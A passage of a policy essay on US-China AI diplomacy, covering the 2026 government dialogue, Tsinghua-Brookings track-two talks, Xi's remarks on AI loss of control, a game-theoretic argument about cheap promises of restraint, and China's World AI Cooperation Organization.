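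The May 2026 agreement to start a government dialogue on AI revived an official channel. Chinese and American officials had met in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, without announcing any agreement on limits. Unofficial contacts were much steadier. According to the Chinese edition of the Tsinghua report, the university's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had held 14 rounds of talks since October 2019. Each side had also published three reports on AI terminology, which help clarify words such as *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

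These contacts continued through several rounds of chip controls, so rivalry has not ended cooperation among experts. It is harder to judge whether rivalry will stop governments from accepting limits. Concordia AI's newsletter described Chinese experts as "cautiously optimistic" when the dialogue was announced. But the governments had agreed to talk, which a state can do while still racing.

The essays in the Tsinghua report cover more subjects than Gao does. When discussion of Donald Trump's visit to China centred on tariffs, trade and semiconductors, Xiao Qian argued that China and the United States should not neglect AI safety. Dong Ting considers cooperation against AI disinformation. Gao treats political manipulation by AI mainly as something the US government may do to others, whereas Dong's subject implies that both countries have an interest in controlling it. An agreement on disinformation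 would count against Gao's darker prediction, but compliance would be hard to check because governments can work through companies and anonymous accounts.

Xi has also spoken about the danger of losing control of AI, which Gao's 2024 article leaves out. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes him at the 2026 World AI Forum calling on people to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Xi also asked for a global framework based on consensus, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. MIRI is an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to stress the hopeful statements.

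Such statements are weak evidence of what a government will do. The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1990 why a promise to cooperate can carry no information even when cooperation would be stable. In the game with accident risk, a state that plans to race gets 2.5 if its rival restrains and only 2 if its rival races. A state therefore gains by promising restraint whether or not it intends to keep the promise. American officials would learn more if China made a real sacrifice, such as letting foreign inspectors into a large data centre, and Chinese officials could ask the same of the United States.

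The World AI Cooperation Organization is closer to Gao's plan for sharing. The Chinese government proposed it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that the details and timetable were still vague. The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with detailed safety proposals, but it was unclear how anyone would carry them out. Xi repeated the proposal for the organisation later that year, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* still found few details. The organisation launched in Shanghai in July 2026.

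An organisation of this kind could give developing countries a say over the terms on which they receive Chinese technology. That would address one weakness in Gao's plan, which asks them to trust China to keep sharing. It would do less to restrain the race itself. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. A Chinese-led organisation could therefore spread models and safety standards among developing countries while the two states with the most computing power agreed their own limits elsewhere or set none.
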